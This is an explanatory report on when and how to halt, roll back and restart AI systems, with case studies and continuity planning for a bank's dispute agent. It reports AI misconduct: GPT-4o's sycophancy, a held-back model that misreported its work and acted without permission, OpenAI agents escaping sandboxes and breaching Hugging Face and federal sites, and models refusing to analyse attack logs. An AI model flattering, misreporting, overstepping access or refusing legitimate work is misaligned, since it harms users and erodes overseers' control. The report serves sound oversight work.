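Research on automatic incident response for AI agents is at an early stage. *AIR* (2026) tested a system that detects an incident, contains it and tries to repair the damage. The tests covered agents that write code, operate computers or control a physical body. The researchers judged the response by hand and found it robust for the coding agent, but some of the incidents were irreversible. The bank can withdraw a mistaken refusal, but a customer who has already missed a rent payment may find it harder to recover.

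### Restarting the agent

Before restarting the agent, the bank should find the cause and confirm that the repaired version correctly decides the disputes the agent got wrong. The bank can then run Wald's test on past disputes whose correct outcomes it knows, leaving out any that engineers used for the repair, since the agent may do well on those without having improved in general.

When the bank decides whether to restart the agent, the worse mistake is to clear it while it is still faulty. The bank might therefore reduce the chance of this, *b*, from 10% to 1%. The repaired agent would then have to decide about 115,000 past disputes without a serious error, instead of 57,000. The bank handles about 115,000 disputes in a few days of normal business. If the agent made any serious errors, it would have to decide more disputes.

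Past disputes cannot show how the agent will handle new kinds of fraud, so the bank should return it to service gradually, starting with 5% of cases. Someone outside the disputes team should approve each increase. The bank can also start the chart at 2.25, half the halting threshold, instead of zero, so that staff approve large refusals from the first day and the chart detects a failed repair sooner.

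Each restart gives a faulty agent another chance to pass the test by luck. deVadoss ran simulations of 24 consecutive restarts, in which some versions failed exactly as often as the limit allowed and should not have passed. When the firm repeated the same test each time, it approved at least one of these versions in 23% of the simulations. Halving the permitted chance of a mistaken approval at every restart reduced this to 1%, but the firm then approved only 21% of the sound versions. The bank could instead limit how many times it restarts the same agent, and replace the agent if the fault returns after a second repair.

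## What happened when AI systems were paused or rolled back?

The bank in the dispute example writes its triggers before it launches its agent. In the best-documented real cases, the company seems to have had no such triggers, and people decided what to do after something had gone wrong. Outsiders often forced the decision. In several cases, someone inside the company had seen a warning earlier, but no rule required anyone to act on it.

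### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

By the morning after the crash, Cruise's staff knew that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. But Cruise kept its taxis on the road until California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stopped them. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed its officials on 3 October ended before the dragging, and that it received the full version ten days later. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet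 connection had probably kept regulators from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging.

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged that the taxis were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless taxis nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after a similar crash. The DMV had already asked Cruise in August to halve its fleet after a taxi collided with a fire engine.

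The DMV acted under a general power to suspend permits when it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, not under a numerical threshold. A threshold based on the crash rate would not have helped, because the taxis had driven too few miles to measure the rate of such a rare crash. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its taxis had driven only about five million driverless miles. A rule to suspend the service after one such injury until someone finds the cause would have stopped the taxis on 3 October.

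The taxi automatically pulled over after the crash, which made the injury worse. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision but dangerous when someone is under the car. A firm that automates a halt therefore has to check that the resulting state is safe in the situation that triggered the halt.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failure.

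OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. Detection therefore took about three days, and the rollback was complete roughly two days later.

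The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and trains the model to produce higher-scoring answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting the flattery.

Before release, the update performed well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions, and those users seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related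 problems. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the testers' vague unease and released the update.

The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. The new reward signal and the A/B test both depended on whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the test had the same flaw as the training. A halt trigger based on user ratings would probably have failed too, since ratings could have stayed high as the model got worse. Releasing the update to a small group first did not help either, because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing in that group.

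A sycophancy test with a threshold could have stopped the release, but the right test is easy to name in hindsight. A more realistic rule would have been to delay any update that made several expert testers uneasy until someone could explain why. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, so even if the testers had objected to every one, week-long delays would have totalled five weeks.

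In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. It reported their concerns only in its second account, a few days later. Anyone who relied on the first account would have concluded that OpenAI had no warning.

In 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and an optional early trial for interested users. In September 2026, it held back a model for similar reasons. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking for permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model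 over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The 2025 promise required OpenAI to hold the model back, but by then the company was also under pressure from a much more serious failure.

### Grok's abusive posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI installed an update that accidentally brought back some old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok then began to draw on users' posts, including extremist ones. It praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes and conspiracy theories.

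The update was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended Grok's replies on X. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still use Grok privately, so the stop was only partial. xAI then removed the old instructions, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Musk at first partly blamed users, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but xAI later blamed its own update.

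The 16 hours include both the time xAI took to notice the problem and the time it took to decide what to do, but it is unclear how long each took. If staff learned of the posts in the morning, they took most of a working day to act. If they learned in the afternoon, they acted quickly but had missed public posts on X. Either way, installing the update late at night may have lengthened the delay.

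xAI already knew from earlier incidents that changing Grok's instructions could cause trouble. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's published system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and its chief engineer said that "the system is working as it should" (Fortune, 2025). In May, after an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI promised a round-the-clock monitoring team. That team either did not notice the July posts quickly or could not stop them quickly.

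A written trigger would probably have worked faster here than in the GPT-4o case, because praise for Hitler is much easier to recognise than flattery. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI companies use automated filters to screen a model's outputs as it produces them, and slower checks to review conversations afterwards. Suppose a filter normally flags 5 of every 10,000 replies as hateful. A rule that suspends public replies when the rate reaches 50 in 10,000 could stop a fault like Grok's as soon as enough people have used the chatbot, even in the middle of the night. A false alarm would do little harm, because it would only stop the chatbot from posting jokes and arguments for an hour.

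### Claude Code's decline

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and edits software. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, none of them to the underlying models. Willison (2026) points out that the faults were in the "harness", the software that surrounds the models.

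Anthropic made the first change deliberately on 4 March, when it reduced the default amount of reasoning the agent did before answering because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much faster ones. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April it restored the old default. The reversal came 34 days after the change, and Anthropic spent most of that time deciding what to do.

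The second change, which took effect on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the software keep deleting reasoning at every later step of that session. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

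The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. During its investigation, Anthropic removed individual lines of the system prompt and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance with the instruction in place. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the decline looked inconsistent. Small declines are also hard to measure. Suppose an agent completes 60% of test tasks and a change reduces this to 57%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a company would need to run about 4,600 tasks on each version, or fewer if both versions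 attempt the same tasks.

The memory bug also got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, hid the bug from staff. They were in effect using a slightly different product than customers were. Anthropic says users made it possible to find and fix the faults by sending in specific examples.

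A trigger probably would not have helped with the first change, because Anthropic knew about the loss of quality and considered it worthwhile. A trigger based on the broader tests would have blocked the third change if Anthropic had run those tests before releasing it. Each time the bug deleted something, the system had to process text again instead of reusing a stored copy, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. If Anthropic had tracked how often resumed sessions failed to reuse stored text, it might have noticed the bug within a day or two without judging the quality of any answers.

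Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public. It will run a broad set of tests on every system prompt change, and it will hold any change that might reduce quality for a waiting period, then release it gradually. It did not announce a level of decline that would trigger an automatic rollback.

### OpenAI's escaped agents

The most serious case of 2026 involved AI agents that OpenAI was still testing, but the decision about when to stop them was much the same as for a deployed product. On the weekend of 11 July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that 700 agents took part, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

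OpenAI had seen the problem about six weeks earlier. According to the company's technical report, as described in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), staff saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

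Detection was also slow once the agents were loose. They were reportedly active on the open internet for several days, and OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). Meanwhile, Hugging Face was analysing the attack itself with a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, because Anthropic's models refused to examine the attack logs.

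A simple written trigger would very probably have prevented the breach. The bank's agent stops if it reveals one customer's details to another. OpenAI could have had a similar rule that any escape from a sandbox ends the test until someone has closed the gap. It could have set this rule without an error rate or a long record of past failures. The rule would also have had to work automatically, because staff can miss warnings.

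OpenAI paused model development in July, after the attack became public. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the same decision as a pause in frontier training. The difference between slowing and pausing matters for checking whether the company did what it announced.

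OpenAI began a second pause on 25 September, halting the training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The incidents were weeks or months old by then, so public disclosure may have influenced the timing of the pause as much as the incidents did.

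According to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), OpenAI's training pause also covered evaluations and the use of tools by the most powerful models. Four days later, OpenAI released a new model with a "critical" rating for cybersecurity. The two decisions are consistent, since a company can stop training one model while releasing another it has already finished. But people who heard that OpenAI had "paused" might reasonably have expected it to hold back the release too. A halt trigger should therefore state which models and activities it stops.

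OpenAI's condition for resuming was also vague. It would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", without specifying the safeguards or who would check them. The bank's condition for restarting its agent, a set number of past disputes without a serious error, is narrower but much easier to verify.

By 1 September Anthropic had also temporarily halted some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares this pause with OpenAI's. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) points out that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

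### Outsiders and insiders

Outsiders helped identify the problem in every case. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT users shared screenshots of absurd flattery. People on X could read Grok's posts as they appeared. Claude Code's users spent weeks reporting a decline that Anthropic's tests didn't initially reproduce. Users have an advantage over a test team because there are far more of them and they do things nobody thought to test.

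But companies sometimes saw signs of a problem before outsiders did. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o before any customer used it, and its staff saw agents escape weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Cruise knew about the dragging before the DMV did. In these three cases, better monitoring would have helped little unless someone also had to act on the results. A halt trigger is most useful in this situation because it sets in advance what action a warning justifies.

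Grok and Claude Code mainly needed better detection. The companies could have used complaints as one of their indicators, for example by starting an investigation when reports of forgetfulness reached three times their usual level. Complaints are a good reason for staff to check the system the same day, but they don't justify an automatic halt on their own, because people can organise to send them and some will complain about any change.

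### Halts that never become public

These cases are probably not typical. A company that rolls back a bad update within ten minutes has little reason to publicize it, so the public record contains few quick, successful halts. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports a global survey in which 74% of enterprises had rolled back a customer-facing AI agent after deployment. Even if some of them counted minor corrections, this suggests that many halts never became public.

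Harms that never led to a halt are also easy to miss. Over half of UK firms reported that an AI agent had "gone rogue" and affected their business or customers (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*). Few of those incidents can have made the news. Even Perez's collection, in which most incidents involved no halt, leaves out any harm that nobody reported.

Near misses are even harder to find. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect near-miss reports, but that no widely adopted system does this for AI. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already occurred. The sandbox escapes that OpenAI saw in May were near misses until July, and other companies might have learned from them if OpenAI had reported them at the time.

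The missing cases bias the evidence in both directions. A fault that internal monitoring catches early never reaches the public, and leaving out these quick, quiet halts makes companies look slower than they are and outsiders look more important. Companies also look more willing to stop than they are, because harms that didn't lead to a halt are left out. The times below therefore shouldn't be read as averages, but they show how long a fault can last at a well-funded company.

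### Times and triggers

None of the companies appears to have had a numerical halt trigger for the fault that led to its pause or rollback. The DMV decided to stop Cruise's taxis in California, and in the other cases the company decided for itself.

| Case | First known warning | From onset to detection | From detection to action | Trigger that might have worked sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Cruise's staff learned of the dragging | By the next morning | About three weeks until the permits were suspended | Suspend after one serious injury of this kind |
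| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Expert testers, before release | About three days | Hours to the first fix; about two days to full rollback | Delay the release until someone explains the testers' unease |
| Grok, July 2025 | Public posts on X | Unclear; 16 hours including the decision | Unclear | Suspend replies when a filter flags ten times the usual number |
| Claude Code: less reasoning, March 2026 | Users' complaints | Soon after release | About a month | Probably none, since the change was deliberate |
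| Claude Code: memory bug, March 2026 | Users' complaints | Unclear; more than a week to find the cause | Fixed 15 days after release | Investigate when resumed sessions stop reusing stored text |
| Claude Code: short answers, April 2026 | A broader set of tests | Up to four days | Immediate | Run the broader tests before release |
| OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026 | Staff saw models escape in late May | Unclear | About six weeks from the warning to the breach; paused in July | End the test after any escape |

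## What does stopping an AI system break?

Stopping a faulty AI system early limits the harm it does, but the people who rely on it then have to manage without it. A firm should therefore plan for the halt as a disruption. The system has to reach a safe state, in which it can remain without causing further harm, and a fallback has to take over its work. If the firm wants to roll back, the earlier version must still exist and must work with the current data and software.

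### Reaching a safe state

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road with their hazard lights on, which worsened the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

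On an ordinary day, it is sensible for one uncertain car to stop and wait for a person to help. During a power cut, many cars doing this at once can block the streets. The delay also grows quickly once requests exceed what staff can handle. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 60. After an hour, 2,400 requests are waiting, and the last will take two hours to reach. Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out, which reduces the number of requests.

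Banks could create a similar queue. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) advised firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when AI agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A firm that does this should also estimate how many agents might need approval at the same time, because a market fall or a supplier's outage could trigger requests from all of them at once.

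An AI agent that works only with software can also stop at a dangerous point. If a bank switches off an agent that moves money between accounts, the agent may have taken the money out of one account but not yet paid it into the other. The Financial Stability Board warned in its June draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, and that a malfunctioning agent can disrupt the systems connected to it. The draft describes kill switches that range from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people.

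A gradual handover lets the agent finish what it has started, but shutdown takes longer, and a faulty agent may do more harm in the meantime. The bank can avoid this choice by keeping a record of unfinished transfers outside the agent, so that staff or simpler software can complete or reverse them after an immediate stop.

Some actions cannot be reversed. Stopping an agent after it has deleted the only copy of a file does not bring the file back. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test at a large life insurer in which an AI agent tried to delete data files. EthicAI, a UK company that assesses AI governance, proposes in its *Response to Consultation* to the FSB that firms classify an agent's actions by whether they can be undone, then require approval for the irreversible ones or have the agent carry them out in stages. Firms would also trace how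 a mistaken action could spread through connected systems before anyone contained it.

### Handing the work to people

For important uses of an outside supplier's AI, the FSB advises firms to develop robust exit strategies, which may include switching to another supplier or continuing the service manually. It also advises them to make sure they can export their data in a form another system can use.

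One of the FSB's examples suggests how hard it could be to return to manual work. A large international insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of whether it might cover a client. Underwriters used to take a day to answer a simple request and two or three days for a complex one. An AI system now drafts an assessment in about 45 seconds for the underwriters to review. If the insurer lost this system for two weeks, its underwriters would have to draft nearly 2,000 assessments by hand. The insurer could manage if it still had enough underwriters with time for the work, but if it had used the savings to reduce or redeploy the team, it could not match its old turnaround times.

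The remaining staff may also have lost some of their skill. EthicAI objects that the FSB's draft assumes firms can return to manual work and does not address whether their staff can still do it after years of relying on AI. It recommends regular "AI-off" drills for critical work, checks that staff have kept their skills, and a register of the tasks that depend on AI. A second supplier would not solve this problem, because the firm could still have nobody who can do the work without AI.

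EthicAI sells assessments of how firms use AI, so it would benefit from stricter checks, and it argues that people lose skills without measuring the loss. The best evidence so far comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it for other patients. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after. Other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall, and finding growths on a screen is a different skill from judging a disputed payment. But the study compared only the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after, so a firm should not assume that skills will last for years without practice. The FSB's final report lists workforce deskilling as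 a risk of AI, according to DIGIT.

Firms can choose designs that keep a fallback in use. In another FSB example, a retail lender plans to run its new machine-learning model alongside its older non-AI model to compare their results. Running both also keeps the older model supplied with current data and ready to take over. In a third example, a bank's AI agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to catch them, which the bank's fraud team reviews before using. If the bank stopped the agent, the existing rules could keep screening payments, though they would become less effective as fraudsters changed their methods. Both designs duplicate some work, but they let the firms stop the newer system on weaker evidence of a problem.

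### Restoring an earlier version

The FSB's draft warns that rollback "can be challenging (or impossible)" for some AI systems whose performance declines after a version change. It does not explain why, but several reasons are likely. A model that keeps learning from new data has no earlier version to restore unless somebody saves copies, and a month-old copy will lack anything the model has learned since. An agent may also keep a memory of past work in a separate database. The FSB warns that attackers can plant false information there, and rolling back the model would not remove it.

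The software around the model changes too. Engineers rewrite instructions to suit a new version and adapt other programs to its new output format. Knight Capital's rollback spread its fault because the old code interpreted a setting on incoming orders differently. A bank should therefore save the model, its instructions, its memory and its connections to other programs together, and test that the whole set still runs on current data.

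Often, only the developer can restore the model itself. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmth or felt they had lost a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying users could have it back. He later said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people used in their work. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly because it was still running the model for outside software developers.

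No fault had prompted OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, but a safety halt would have affected these users similarly and might have drawn the same protests. In April, OpenAI had rolled back an update to the model because it flattered people, and the users most attached to a flattering model may be the ones it harms most. A developer that expects to restore a model whenever enough people complain does not really have a halt trigger. A developer can still reduce the harm of a halt by giving users notice where the fault allows it, a way to save their work and a reasonable substitute. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice when it finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

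A deployer such as the bank can stop sending work to a model, switch to another supplier, and restore its own instructions and data. It can return to an older version of the model only while the supplier still offers it. Only the developer can bring back a retired version, reverse an unannounced change or withdraw the model from every customer. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the trained parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore restore a retired model, but customers would have to wait for it to do so. A deployer can keep and run its own copy of an open-weight model if it has the computers and staff.

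The bank can protect itself partly by contract. The FSB recommends terms on business continuity and termination, and some large banks in its examples have updated their contracts to cover notice of changes. A bank might also ask its supplier to keep each version available for 90 days after replacing it. A sensible contract would exempt versions that the developer has found dangerous, because it would otherwise penalise the developer for stopping them. Because of that exemption, the bank still needs a fallback that does not depend on that supplier.

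### When many firms use the same model

A single bank can hire temporary staff or move its work to another supplier, but this is much harder if its competitors are trying to do the same. Suppose ten banks use the same model to decide card disputes, and each plans to borrow 95 trained people from the same outsourcing company. If the company has 200 such people, it could meet any one bank's request, but all ten banks together would need 950. A second AI supplier could run short of computing capacity in the same way. EthicAI adds that staff skills may decline at many firms at once, because they have adopted similar tools and reorganised their work around them.

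UK financial firms already depend heavily on outside AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. High-materiality systems are those that matter most to a firm. The figure does not measure how many of them share a supplier, which determines how much one halt would disrupt. But the Bank of England wrote in November 2026 that developments in frontier AI were deepening the connections between financial firms through common technologies and suppliers.

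Two outages in 2025 give some idea of how one supplier's failure spreads. On 10 June a fault disrupted ChatGPT for much of the day. On 20 October a fault at an Amazon Web Services site in Virginia affected services around the world, including Lloyds Bank's in the UK. Amazon repaired the original fault in about three hours but needed roughly another twelve to restore everything, partly because one of its systems could not keep up with the backlog. A firm that restarts an AI system after a long halt could have the same problem if it releases all the waiting work at once.

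On 18 November a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for several hours. A firm that used one as the fallback for the other could have lost both. The file supplied data to a machine-learning model that detects automated visitors. Cloudflare recovered by replacing the file with an earlier version, which worked because it still had a good copy that the rest of its system could read.

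All three outages ended within a day, so many firms could wait for service to return. The outages are good evidence that suppliers share hidden dependencies, but they provide little evidence of whether a firm could work for weeks without its main model.

The UK and the EU each have rules for technology suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The UK rules took effect in January 2025 and apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. A designated supplier must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for services that matter to financial stability, much as a bank sets an impact tolerance, and must be able to end a service in an orderly way. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated none and urged the government to designate major AI and cloud suppliers.

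The EU moved faster, and its financial supervisors named 19 critical suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act in November 2025. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many firms use AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither set of rules requires a developer to keep an old version of a model available. Supervisors could reasonably require developers to tell them which important services would fail if a model stopped, since no single customer can find this out.

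### Two weeks without the main model

Firms could test their readiness now with a scenario. At 4 p.m. on a Friday, the developer of the firm's main AI model announces that it has found a serious fault and will withdraw every version in an hour. The model stays off for two weeks. Other firms lose it too, so temporary staff and rival suppliers are hard to find.

This severe scenario has a partial precedent. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and restored it four weeks later. Few firms then relied on ChatGPT, a consumer chatbot, but a similar order today could cause far more disruption.

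The bank with the card-dispute agent had planned to call on about 95 people within two days. They can decide 2,000 large claims a day, as many as arrive. If they take the full two days to start, 4,000 claims will already be waiting. The backlog will never shrink, so every later customer will wait two days, which is exactly the bank's impact tolerance. To clear the backlog by the end of the fortnight, the bank needs about 111 people.

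The older program that provisionally refunds smaller claims also becomes expensive. It would handle 672,000 of them over two weeks. If the agent normally refuses a tenth of these claims, and they average £50 each, the program would pay out about £3.4 million that the bank might have to recover. The bank should set a limit on this loss too, because fraudsters may notice that it has stopped refusing small claims.

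The bank can decide in advance what counts as a pass. The error limit below assumes that the fallback makes 8 serious errors per 100,000 cases, or about 56 in two weeks, and leaves some margin for chance.

| Time | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The agent takes no new cases and staff have a list of every unfinished one | The bank loses a case or pays a claim twice |
| First day | Staff have found every service that uses the model, including inside suppliers' products | A service that nobody had listed stops working |
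| From day 2 | Every customer with a large claim gets a decision within two days | Any of them waits longer |
| Whole fortnight | The fallback makes no more than 70 serious errors, and losses on small claims stay within the limit | The bank exceeds either limit |
| Day 14 | The backlog has gone | The bank needs the model back in order to catch up |
| Restart | The returned model passes the usual tests, then starts with 5% of cases | The bank sends it all the cases at once |

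The bank can learn most of this without switching its agent off for a fortnight. It could send 5% of disputes to the fallback for two weeks, which would occupy about five people on large claims and show whether their speed and accuracy hold up. It could then stop the agent completely for one day to test the handover. The staff must work without other tools built on the same model, such as one that summarises a customer's documents, because they would lose those too in a real halt.

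A bank cannot test on its own whether a second supplier could serve every firm that wanted to switch. The FSB suggests that firms explore joint scenario tests with AI suppliers. The Bank of England could include the loss of an AI model in its 2027 stress test. The suppliers would need to take part and disclose their spare capacity and which customers they would serve first.

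## What triggers a halt under frontier developers' policies and AI law?

The developer of a frontier model cannot wait for an attack with a biological weapon before acting, as the bank can wait for a few serious errors by its card-dispute agent. Leading developers have therefore written policies that depend on what a model can do, whether or not it has harmed anyone. These policies mostly govern the training and release of new models and contain few firm promises to stop. EU law goes further and lets regulators seek a model's withdrawal, while California and New York mainly require developers to publish their plans and report incidents.

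### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is the highest probability a developer will accept for a harm of a given size, such as a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or stop. For example, a model might cross one when it can guide someone with basic biology training through making a known pathogen.

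*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A risk threshold directly expresses what people care about, such as the probability of an attack, but nobody can yet estimate that probability reliably. Capabilities are easier to test, but a list of them does not explain why a developer should stop at one level rather than another. The paper suggests that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would create that much risk, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. It adds that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

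Suppose a developer decides that its model may cause at most one additional attack every hundred years, or 0.01 a year. It can use a simple estimate:

**additional attacks per year = groups that try × share that get past the safeguards × increase in each group's chance of success**

If 20 groups a year would try and the model had no safeguards, it could raise each group's chance of success by no more than one in 2,000. If safeguards stopped 19 of the 20 groups, the model could raise the remaining group's chance by up to one in 100. The developer would then look for a laboratory task that only a model giving roughly that much help could complete, and set its capability threshold there.

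The estimate depends on guesses. If 200 groups tried instead of 20, the limit would be ten times too high, so the estimate is a poor basis for daily decisions. But it explains why developers usually respond to a dangerous capability by adding safeguards instead of stopping, since good safeguards allow a more capable model at the same risk. It also shows that a risk threshold is more like a bank's risk appetite than its impact tolerance, because an impact tolerance is set without considering how likely the event is.

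Karnofsky (2024) called promises of this kind "if-then commitments". If a model gains a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay or stop if those safeguards are missing. People who disagree about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because it requires little of developers until a model meets the condition. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, says in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of a company-wide policy in 2023. Also in 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out a range of deployment corrections for dangers that become apparent only after release.

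### Anthropic's policy

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains four capability thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses another if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon. A third covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

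The fourth threshold, automated research, is the only one with numbers. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all its researchers at no more than about five times the cost. The company would also meet it if it observed or expected AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation had plausibly caused much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year makes AI development 9 times more effective, a doubled year would make it about 81 times more effective.

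Anthropic's policy does not automatically require it to stop anything when a threshold is crossed. The policy recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" at that point that the risk is under control, but Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation regardless of what other companies do. It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both dependent on its competitors, though it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold. Under the policy, this did not trigger an automatic halt.

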